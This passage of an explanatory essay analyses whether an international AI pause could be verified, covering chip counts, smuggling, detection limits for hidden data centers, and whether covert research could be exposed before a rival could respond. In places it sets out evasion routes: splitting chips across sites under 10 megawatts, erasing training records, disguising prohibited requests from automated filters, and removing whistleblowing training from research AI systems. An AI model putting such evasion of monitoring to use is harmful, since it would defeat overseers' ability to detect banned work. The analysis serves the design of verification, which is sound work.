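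The two models also describe different kinds of cheating. In Plan A, the hidden project has a small stock of diverted chips. In Gan's model, the follower secretly restarts its normal research program, which grows with all the chips the country installs. If auditors controlled nearly all of those chips, a secret program would progress much more slowly than the one Gan models. His dates are more plausible if a government used its declared data centers for banned research, or if the audits were weak.

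### The security cost of inspection

In Gan's model, the only drawback of monitoring is the money and effort it takes. He notes that this leaves out the political scientists Coe and Vaynman's (2020) argument that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also threaten the inspected country's security. An inspector who confirms that a military data center is not training a banned model might also learn which weapons the center helps design or where its defenses are weak. A government might therefore reject inspections even if it did not intend to cheat.

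Gan's dates may therefore be too optimistic. If exposing military secrets cost each country as much as the inspections, the total cost would double, and the countries in his example would never agree to pause.

Plan A would deliberately accept part of this risk, because each country would have to know where the other's new data centers were and be able to destroy them. To protect other secrets, the AI Futures Project hopes for devices that can check what chips are doing without revealing the data they process. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. If it worked, inspections could cost less and expose fewer secrets.

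### Whether an agreement strengthens the motive for secrecy

Gan's values support the view that a ban makes secret work more valuable. A secret advance is worth 3.2 while the rival waits, but only 1.0 in an open race, because the rival is advancing too.

This temptation also depends on how strict the ban is. One of Plan A's authors compared a hidden project with 100,000 chips under Plan A to one of the same size under a complete shutdown. Under Plan A, the project would gain little, because the AI that everyone could lawfully use would keep improving. Under a shutdown, a team that kept improving its methods might by 2040 be only a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else had made no progress. The author did not think it obvious which arrangement would be safer. A critic who favored the shutdown replied that a secret AI would be less dangerous in a world with few other chips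 or robots for it to use.

The opposing view is that rivalry already makes AI work secret and that an agreement would weaken this motive for secrecy. Kokotajlo says companies hide their research for competitive and public relations reasons, and Plan A would require them to publish it. The Soviet Union had likewise worked secretly on biological weapons for decades before it signed a ban. The critic who favored a shutdown also thought that governments willing to accept such strict limits would be too afraid of AI to start a secret project. The critic put the chance that spies would expose such a project at over 70 percent and expected other countries to bomb it.

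Each view can be right about a different motive. A government may hide AI work because it fears that its rival is ahead, or because it hopes to get ahead while its rival has stopped. Inspections that both sides trust would reduce that fear, but they would not remove the hope of getting ahead unless they were also likely to detect cheating in time for the rival to respond.

If Gan is right, cheating becomes more attractive as chips accumulate. An agreement might therefore reduce secret work in its first year or two but encourage it later, unless monitoring became cheaper or governments also limited the number of new chips.

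## How large a hidden AI data center can be

A secret project's progress during a pause would depend on how much computing capacity it could hide. Inspectors can look for hidden capacity by accounting for the chips that factories have made, or by searching for the buildings that hold them. Public studies suggest that chip records would leave roughly a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, and that satellites can usually reveal data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts.

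### Counting the world's chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well the checks in eight proposals for AI agreements would work against progressively smaller sites. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales and ownership, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier chips. The paper calls these "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents.

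Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to a named company. This was largely because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, Epoch AI found. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counted as one group. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known owners and unknown ones. Epoch AI thinks these include dozens of smaller cloud companies, state-backed projects, scientific laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips.

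Most of these owners have no obvious reason to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of their chips too, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. This estimate is a judgment about what further work would find, so the true number could be several times higher or lower. A million is about 5 percent of the stock, well above the 0.1 to 1.4 percent that Plan A estimates China could divert. But Koopmanschap and Barten relied on public information, while Plan A assumes that two governments search company records together.

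Inspectors may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified sites holding only 15 percent of the world's chips. Epoch AI now covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, although the world's stock has also grown. Some chips are not in a data center. Epoch AI estimated that only 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, because new chips take time to install.

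### What smuggling shows about missing chips

Smuggling into China is the best-documented example of chips disappearing from official records. Epoch AI combined two calculations to reach a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025.

The first starts with chips that left legal supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia hardware. In another case, a Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

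Epoch AI then guessed that investigators had detected about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median estimate of 530,000.

The second calculation multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells, and gives a median of 700,000 chips. The two results are similar, but both ranges extend from about 200,000 to well over a million.

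Other estimates provide limited support. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000, but he and Epoch AI both relied on the same earlier study of 2024 smuggling. Trade statistics are more independent. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports. The difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices.

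Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips from its count for Chinese companies, so most of them are probably among the 3.36 million chips with other or unknown owners. The smuggled chips are unlikely to be in one place, since one dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. If China joined an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, it would have to register any of these chips that were in larger clusters, but foreign inspectors would have no complete sales record to check the register against.

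### Why new chips are easier to track

A new AI chip has to pass through a few factories. TSMC fabricates most of the logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors at these factories could record each chip as it was made and track it to a registered data center. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

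Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could keep new chips under control, even if an agreement set a very low limit on computation. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex. If governments controlled all new chips, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

This conclusion assumes that the controls work as planned. Koopmanschap and Barten did not study how the United States and China would check each other's factories, and these checks would be hardest for chips made in China. For now, unchecked Chinese chips would add little computing capacity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

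Chips sold before tracking begins are harder to account for. Their buyers may have resold them, moved them or gone out of business, and nobody was required to keep records for inspectors. The later an agreement begins, the more chips could be unaccounted for. If it began when the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, as in Plan A's scenario for 2029, 5 percent of them would be 10 million.

### Cooling and electricity

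A data center turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment is the clearest outward sign of what it is. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that large cooling towers would look out of place on a building that small. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do.

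The table shows how this sign fades. Its last column uses the same assumptions about chip speed as Scher and colleagues.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling that an analyst would see | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | about 9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
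| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same equipment on a much larger scale | about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Electricity records could help inspectors find a hidden data center, because data centers use power steadily through the day and night while most commercial buildings do not. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and at the 1-megawatt scale, large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses do too. Inspectors would also need the local utility's records, and a suspected government might refuse to provide them.

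The number of sites to check grows quickly when smaller data centers are included. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first range is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites.

### The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit

The limit comes from a computer program, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It identified every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

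Four misses are too few to show that small sites can't be detected. A search that finds 30 percent of them would still miss all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single open study. They think it shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but they also think more effort or secret intelligence methods might reveal smaller sites.

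The limit could also be too optimistic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and warns that smaller ones may lack clear features. It concludes that publicly available images work well for tracking construction but poorly for finding unknown data centers. Searching a whole country is harder than recognizing a data center in a selected image, because even a low false-alarm rate would flag thousands of buildings to investigate. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat satellites as a first filter.

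Satellite images are more useful once analysts know where to look. In April 2025, the company building a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations. Estimates of a site's power capacity from images are less precise. Epoch AI's method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, based on its cooling equipment, while the published plan was for 300.

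All of this concerns data centers that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that active concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide, but they describe the evidence as thin. A hidden cluster also cannot contain more chips than are missing, which gives a much looser upper bound of about a million.

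### One percent of the world's chips

If 1 percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents went missing, a share within Plan A's range, the hidden stock would be 202,000. At 10 megawatts per 10,000, it would draw about 202 megawatts.

Estimates based on real data centers are similar. Epoch AI lists 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts at Colossus 2, also in Memphis, and 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1,037 megawatts at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. At those ratios of power per H100-equivalent, the hidden stock would draw about 170 to 260 megawatts. Cooling and other overhead would add 20 to 50 percent.

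As a single site, it would be 20 times the 10-megawatt limit and twice the largest size that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out. Google has a data center of almost exactly this size in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts it at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts, based on satellite images, regulatory filings and other evidence. Google did not hide the site, but the comparison suggests an intelligence service would have a good chance of finding one like it.

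The same chips could fill about 20 sites of 10 megawatts, 40 of 5 megawatts or 200 of 1 megawatt. The 5-megawatt and 1-megawatt sites would all be below the limit. Researchers already face this problem with lawful data centers. 404 Media reported that Epoch AI acknowledges that many obscure sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that advances in distributed training, which divides a run among separate locations, could let several clusters of about 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. At full efficiency, all 202,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Slower connections between sites would reduce that total, but even a tenth of it would be 170 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

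More sites also give inspectors more chances. If they have a probability *q* of finding each site, and their searches are independent, the probability that they find at least one of *n* sites is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each of 40 hidden sites had a 5 percent chance of being found, there would be an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. The result is about the same for 200 sites with a 1 percent chance each. These probabilities are only illustrations. They also assume that each site's chance is independent, but similar sites might all escape notice for the same reason. A single discovery would prove a violation, though it might leave most of the hidden chips in place.

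### Why the problem gets harder each year

As training methods improve, a hidden stock of old chips can become more dangerous without growing. An agreement that aims to prevent a given capability must therefore lower its limit on computing power, and inspectors have to find smaller sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how fast the required computation falls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year, but the rate probably differs between capabilities, and an agreement that restricted research might slow the decline. The table shows how much the rate matters for a capability that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today.

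| Yearly fall in required computation | Years until 10,000 are enough | Years until 1,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Factor of 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Factor of 5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

At the middle rate, a project that inspectors could probably find today would fit into a site barely large enough to detect in about two years. Two years after that, its cooling equipment would look like a hospital's.

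More efficient chips have a similar effect, because satellites detect heat and cooling equipment, not computation. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in 2028. At that ratio, a hidden 10-megawatt site could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, if the project could get the chips.

The size of the data center needed to break the rules also depends on the legal limit on training computation. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes four proposals that set such a limit. Two prohibit runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, one above 10²⁵ and one, by Scher and colleagues, above 10²⁴. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would need about 117,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would need only about 120.

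A strict limit is therefore much harder to verify, but it leaves a margin of safety because a hidden run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model weaker than those already in use. If the computation required for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, that margin would disappear in a little over six years, when a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴.

### Which checks could close the gap

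*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups ten methods by whether they require little or no access to the suspected country, that country's permission, or rules about the chips themselves. Satellites need no permission, but they work worst against small sites. Two more detailed studies give satellites a supporting role and differ mainly on what inspectors should rely on instead.

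Scher and Thiergart would track chips first. They argue that chips are more closely tied than buildings to the activity an agreement would restrict, and that their narrow supply chain makes them easier to track. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras to confirm that none leave.

Later, chips could report their locations by replying to signals from a trusted server. The delay would show how far away a chip could be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometers from the server. Using several servers could narrow down the area. This would spare governments some intrusive visits, but today's chips are probably not secure enough for others to trust their replies.

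Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would combine six largely independent layers of checking:

- security features built into chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- intelligence work by other governments

They interviewed 18 experts and concluded that a full version of each layer could verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six. They list ruling out hidden data centers as a separate task for the layers. Their study covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it offers less reassurance about a project that could succeed with a few hundred.

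Both studies expect the technical checks to need much more research. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they describe are years from being ready, although they think physical access could often replace them. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around the chip features and attached devices until engineers solve many remaining problems. They think the layers that depend on people are the most readily available, but do not know how well these would work.

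Chip tracking and layered checks would both work best on chips that inspectors already know about. A power sensor cannot measure a chip nobody has registered, and factory records that begin with an agreement will not cover chips sold years earlier. To find those older chips, governments would have to rely on past sales records, intelligence and people who know where the chips went.

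## Whether secret AI work is harder to expose than nuclear or chemical work

Nuclear and chemical inspectors have also had to rely on old records, intelligence and informants to find what a state did not declare, but some researchers think AI work would be much harder to expose. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable". It argues that chemical and biological weapons need facilities that leave physical traces and that nuclear weapons need large enrichment plants, whereas a developer can train a model covertly and copy its weights instantly.

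The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more hopeful. It describes computing power as physical, measurable and concentrated in a few companies, which makes it easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The two papers disagree partly because they focus on different stages of the work. Training a frontier model takes a lot of hardware, but much of the research behind it takes very little, and so does storing the finished model.

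### A comparison by feature

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI | Is AI harder to expose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Uranium or plutonium, centrifuge parts | Precursors, many with ordinary uses | Advanced chips from a few factories | Not for large projects |
| Size and power | Enrichment plants, sometimes underground | A laboratory for grams, a plant for an arsenal | 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, 8 kilowatts for eight | Only for small projects |
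| Physical residue | Particles that can last for years | Impurities and breakdown products | Heat during the work, then records that staff can erase | Yes |
| People needed | 130,000 in the Manhattan Project, fewer in later programs | A few chemists for grams, many more for an arsenal | Hundreds at current developers | Yes, if AI replaces most of them |
| Ordinary uses of the site | Power and research | Industry, medicine and protection | Commercial computing | About the same |
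| Copying the product | Each weapon needs more nuclear material | Each weapon needs more agent | Anyone with the weights can copy them | Yes |
| Time to completion | Usually years | Years for an arsenal, much less for a few grams | Months, once the chips are running | Yes |

Nuclear and chemical inspections have been less reliable at exposing secret work than this debate often assumes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the OPCW's declarations, sampling and inspections with making covert chemical programs difficult to maintain. Yet for more than a decade these checks failed to find Syria's undeclared weapons. A data center with 100,000 chips is also much easier to find than a laboratory that makes a few grams of poison.

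Compared with nuclear or chemical work, secret AI work is hardest to expose after it has ended. Inspectors found enriched uranium in an Iranian workshop even though Iran had renovated it before they arrived. After an AI training run, staff can erase the code, the logs and the intermediate versions of the model, and the chips look the same as chips that served ordinary customers. Utilities and suppliers may still have bills and sales records that show how much computing the site could do, but these don't show what it was used for.

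*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can check, but nobody has a comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm. This gap is a serious problem for an agreement that bans dangerous abilities, but it matters less for one that limits computation, because inspectors can count chips and measure power.

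Copying makes a late discovery worse, because bombing the data center would not destroy a copy kept elsewhere. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, and Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive. But an informant could also carry a copy out as evidence. Vladimir Pasechnik, who informed on the Soviet biological weapons program, could mostly only describe it, whereas a government would struggle to explain away a model more capable than any lawful one.

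### Finding a hidden site

International inspectors rarely find secret sites on their own. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that they receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, combine these with their own limited information and investigate the suspected site. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research center at Uppsala University, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year and the OPCW has about 100 staff for enforcing its treaty. This capacity does little to expose a secret site if nobody knows where to look.

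The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would work similarly. Given credible information about a suspected site, the council could order a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The 24-hour deadline is much shorter than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, but it would still give staff enough time to erase records.

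The draft also makes inspections easier to block. Its council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could stop a visit to its own territory, whereas stopping an inspection under the chemical treaty takes the votes of three quarters of its council.

MIRI, the institute behind the draft, guesses in a blog post that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. It says nobody knows the true number and expects it to shrink as chips wear out. Even 10,000 could carry out a training run far above the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But a site holding all 10,000 would be about large enough for satellites to find reliably, and probably no harder to find than the centrifuge plant that North Korea hid at Yongbyon.

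### Proving what a declared site did

Baker and colleagues describe a two-part check for whether anyone is training a prohibited model at a data center that inspectors already know about. The operator declares each computing job and keeps its code, data and random settings. Inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs on separate computers that both countries have secured, and matching results show that the declarations are accurate. The inspectors then compare the total computation in the declared jobs with what the site could have done, estimated from measurements such as its power use. A large gap would suggest an undeclared job.

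Nuclear accounting works on the same principle, and measurement error limits both. If the comparison is accurate to within 2 percent, the operator of 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 2,000. Those 2,000 chips could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, or 17 times the draft's limit. Baker and colleagues therefore think that outside sensors would be best suited to the early years of an agreement, when a small undeclared share matters less.

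Running a finished model is harder to police than training a new one. If the model can do AI research, inspectors need to know what people are asking it to do. Automated filters could scan the requests and answers, but users might disguise prohibited work.

Under the draft, if inspectors at a declared site could not get enough assurance about how chips were being used, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This would be expensive, and a military might refuse, but it would require no new technology. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), less drastic checks on data centers could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. These checks would need special monitoring hardware in the data centers and a jointly verified facility that could analyze confidential data.

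### Detecting research that needs few chips

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examined how governments could check a ban on research into better AI methods. He cites Barnett's 2025 study of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which would cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices. The draft agreement, which Barnett co-wrote, sets its registration threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, so nobody would have to register this hardware. Scher calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable.

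He concludes that AI research appears harder to detect than past weapons work, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few of them. His catalog of 28 mechanisms includes eight for covert projects:

- secure channels and rewards for whistleblowers
- intelligence on people and organizations already considered high-risk
- intelligence searches for unknown projects
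- interviews with researchers and officials
- international search warrants and inspections
- public orders from leaders to comply
- polygraphs and other lie detection
- sting operations against people willing to join a project or sell it chips

Most of these methods depend on people disclosing what they know, or on investigators already suspecting someone. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most effective. Polygraphs are unproven for screening, though a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Search warrants could turn up notes and code, because researchers usually record their experiments. But an international judge would need a name or an address before issuing a warrant.

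A small secret team could achieve only a limited amount. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at scale. A team testing its methods on monitored chips would have to submit its training code, which inspectors could check for unfamiliar techniques. Otherwise, it would need a large hidden cluster, which is easier to find than a small team.

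Scher also expects a criminal ban to reduce frontier research to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative. The estimate seems more plausible for companies and universities than for a secret state project, whose staff would be breaking the law on their own government's orders.

Of the three tasks, detecting small-scale research looks the hardest. Large hidden sites give off heat and declared sites have known addresses, but neither clue would expose a few researchers with eight chips. Scher says secret data centers are the most difficult challenge. But he worries that teams could use them to test ideas or run AI systems that do research, which can be done at small sites, so he is largely describing the same difficulty.

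Negotiators might respond by leaving such research out of an agreement. War on the Rocks recounts that the 1963 test ban excluded underground nuclear tests, the category that required intrusive inspections. States continued testing underground. If an AI agreement excluded research in the same way, governments could openly develop methods that made its limits on computation easier to evade.

### People who could talk

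Frontier AI work still involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, 529 on Meta's list for Llama 3, and 1,254 on Google's list for Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. A hidden site would also need suppliers, security guards, accountants and officials, any of whom might reveal it.

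The group with the rarest skills is much smaller. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. According to a guess in the MIRI post, progress in AI methods would fall to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working. Foreign intelligence services could plausibly keep track of 500 people, at least until a government trained replacements.

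A larger staff makes a leak more likely, but how much more depends on how willing people are to talk. If each of 300 people had an independent 1 percent chance of revealing the project in a year, the chance of at least one disclosure would be 95 percent, compared with 26 percent for a staff of 30.

The Soviet example suggests that 1 percent could be far too high. Biopreparat had more than 30,000 employees at its peak, and Pasechnik defected almost 15 years after the ban took effect. That is roughly one such defection per 400,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a project with 300 people would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of exposure in a year. However, most Biopreparat employees knew little, and Soviet citizens had few chances to leave or to contact foreigners safely.

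The draft agreement would protect employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and their relatives from retaliation for reporting violations, and cancel any nondisclosure agreement that stopped them from doing so. Member states would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Scher suggests adding rewards modeled on an American program for reporting financial fraud, which has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

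These protections depend on a government letting the staff of its own secret project use them. It could restrict their travel instead, as China reportedly does with some AI researchers. Baker and colleagues propose regular face-to-face meetings between employees and foreign inspectors, so that contacting an inspector would not look suspicious. This might work for staff at known companies, but a government could leave the members of a secret team off the list of employees, though inspectors could compare the list with publication records and ask where missing researchers had gone.

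In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) argues that human sources will become more valuable as AI spreads. Mulligan, a former CIA officer who now works at RAND, expects AI to make satellite analysis and other technical methods cheap for everyone, so an agency's advantage would depend more on well-placed informants. A government could also hide real phone calls among ten times as many fakes, and an informant might know which were real. He adds that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their AI work, and that some may care more about its dangers than about which country wins.

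AI would also help those trying to keep secrets. Mulligan warns that cameras and drones could make it much harder for intelligence officers to meet informants, and that dishonest informants could use AI to invent convincing reports. He also concedes that human sources become less valuable overall as fewer people have access to secrets. His main argument is about the value of human sources compared with other methods, but an AI agreement depends on the total chance of exposure, which could fall even as each remaining informant becomes more valuable.

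Automation could quickly reduce the number of people with access to a secret AI project. Scher wrote in 2026 that humans were still important to AI research but that this would probably change substantially within several years. He notes that once AI systems can do most of the work, a secret project needs computing power but hardly any experts. It would still involve some people, such as the leaders who ordered it and the technicians who replaced broken chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do research to report violations. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation.

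### Exposure before completion

Even if an AI project were as easy to detect as a nuclear one, it might finish before anyone exposed it. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of exposure every month. The probability that it stays hidden for *t* months is

(1 − 0.05)ᵗ.

The last column of the table assumes that other governments need six months after exposure to respond.

| Time to completion | Chance of staying hidden until then | Chance of exposure at least six months before completion |
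|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 54% | 26% |
| 24 months | 29% | 60% |
| 60 months | 5% | 94% |

A five-year weapons program would almost certainly be exposed in time, but a one-year AI project probably would not. Investigators would need about a 23 percent chance of exposing the one-year project each month to leave it the same 5 percent chance of staying hidden. The 26 percent in the table is also below the 32 percent that would deter cheating in Gan's model of a pause.

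The 5 percent figure is only an illustration and, judging by past programs, may be too high. Iraq's enrichment program stayed hidden for ten years. If that were the average, the monthly chance of exposure would be about 0.8 percent, and a one-year project would stay secret about 90 percent of the time.

A real project's risk of exposure would also vary from month to month. Buying chips, recruiting staff and building a site would probably attract more attention than the training itself, and these preparations could add years to the project. A government might avoid much of that risk by preparing before the agreement began or by using chips in an existing data center.

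A cheater can reduce the risk of exposure by using fewer chips for longer. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 12,000 H100s for 100 days or 3,200 for a year. If the monthly chance of exposure were proportional to the number of chips, both plans would carry about the same total risk. But satellites are much less reliable at detecting sites below 10 megawatts, so the smaller site would probably be safer even though it runs longer.

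### When each side is right

There is a strong case that a project to go beyond the frontier of late 2026 would be too large to hide. It would need tens of thousands of rare chips, steady power, specialized cooling and people with uncommon skills, any of which could expose it. The case that AI research is nearly invisible is equally strong, because a small team can improve methods on hardware that nobody has to register, erase the evidence and give the results to a larger project later.

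The table shows how the balance could shift for training. It lists how many H100-equivalents a 100-day run would need if the computation required for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year.

| Computation needed in late 2026 | Late 2026 | Late 2028 | Late 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 117,000 | 13,000 | 1,400 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12,000 | 1,300 | 150 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,200 | 130 | 15 |

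On these assumptions, a project in the top row would be too large to hide easily until about the end of 2028. The 10²⁶ FLOP project is barely large enough to detect reliably in 2026, and by 2030 it would need little more than ordinary air conditioning. Hiding the smallest project would matter less, because many developers can already build such models openly.

These dates depend heavily on the research ban. If it cut progress in AI methods to a third of its current rate, the computation required would fall tenfold in about 6.3 years instead of 2.1. The project in the top row would then need more than 10,000 chips until about 2033. An effective ban could therefore give inspectors several more years in which to find large sites, but the banned research is itself very hard to detect.
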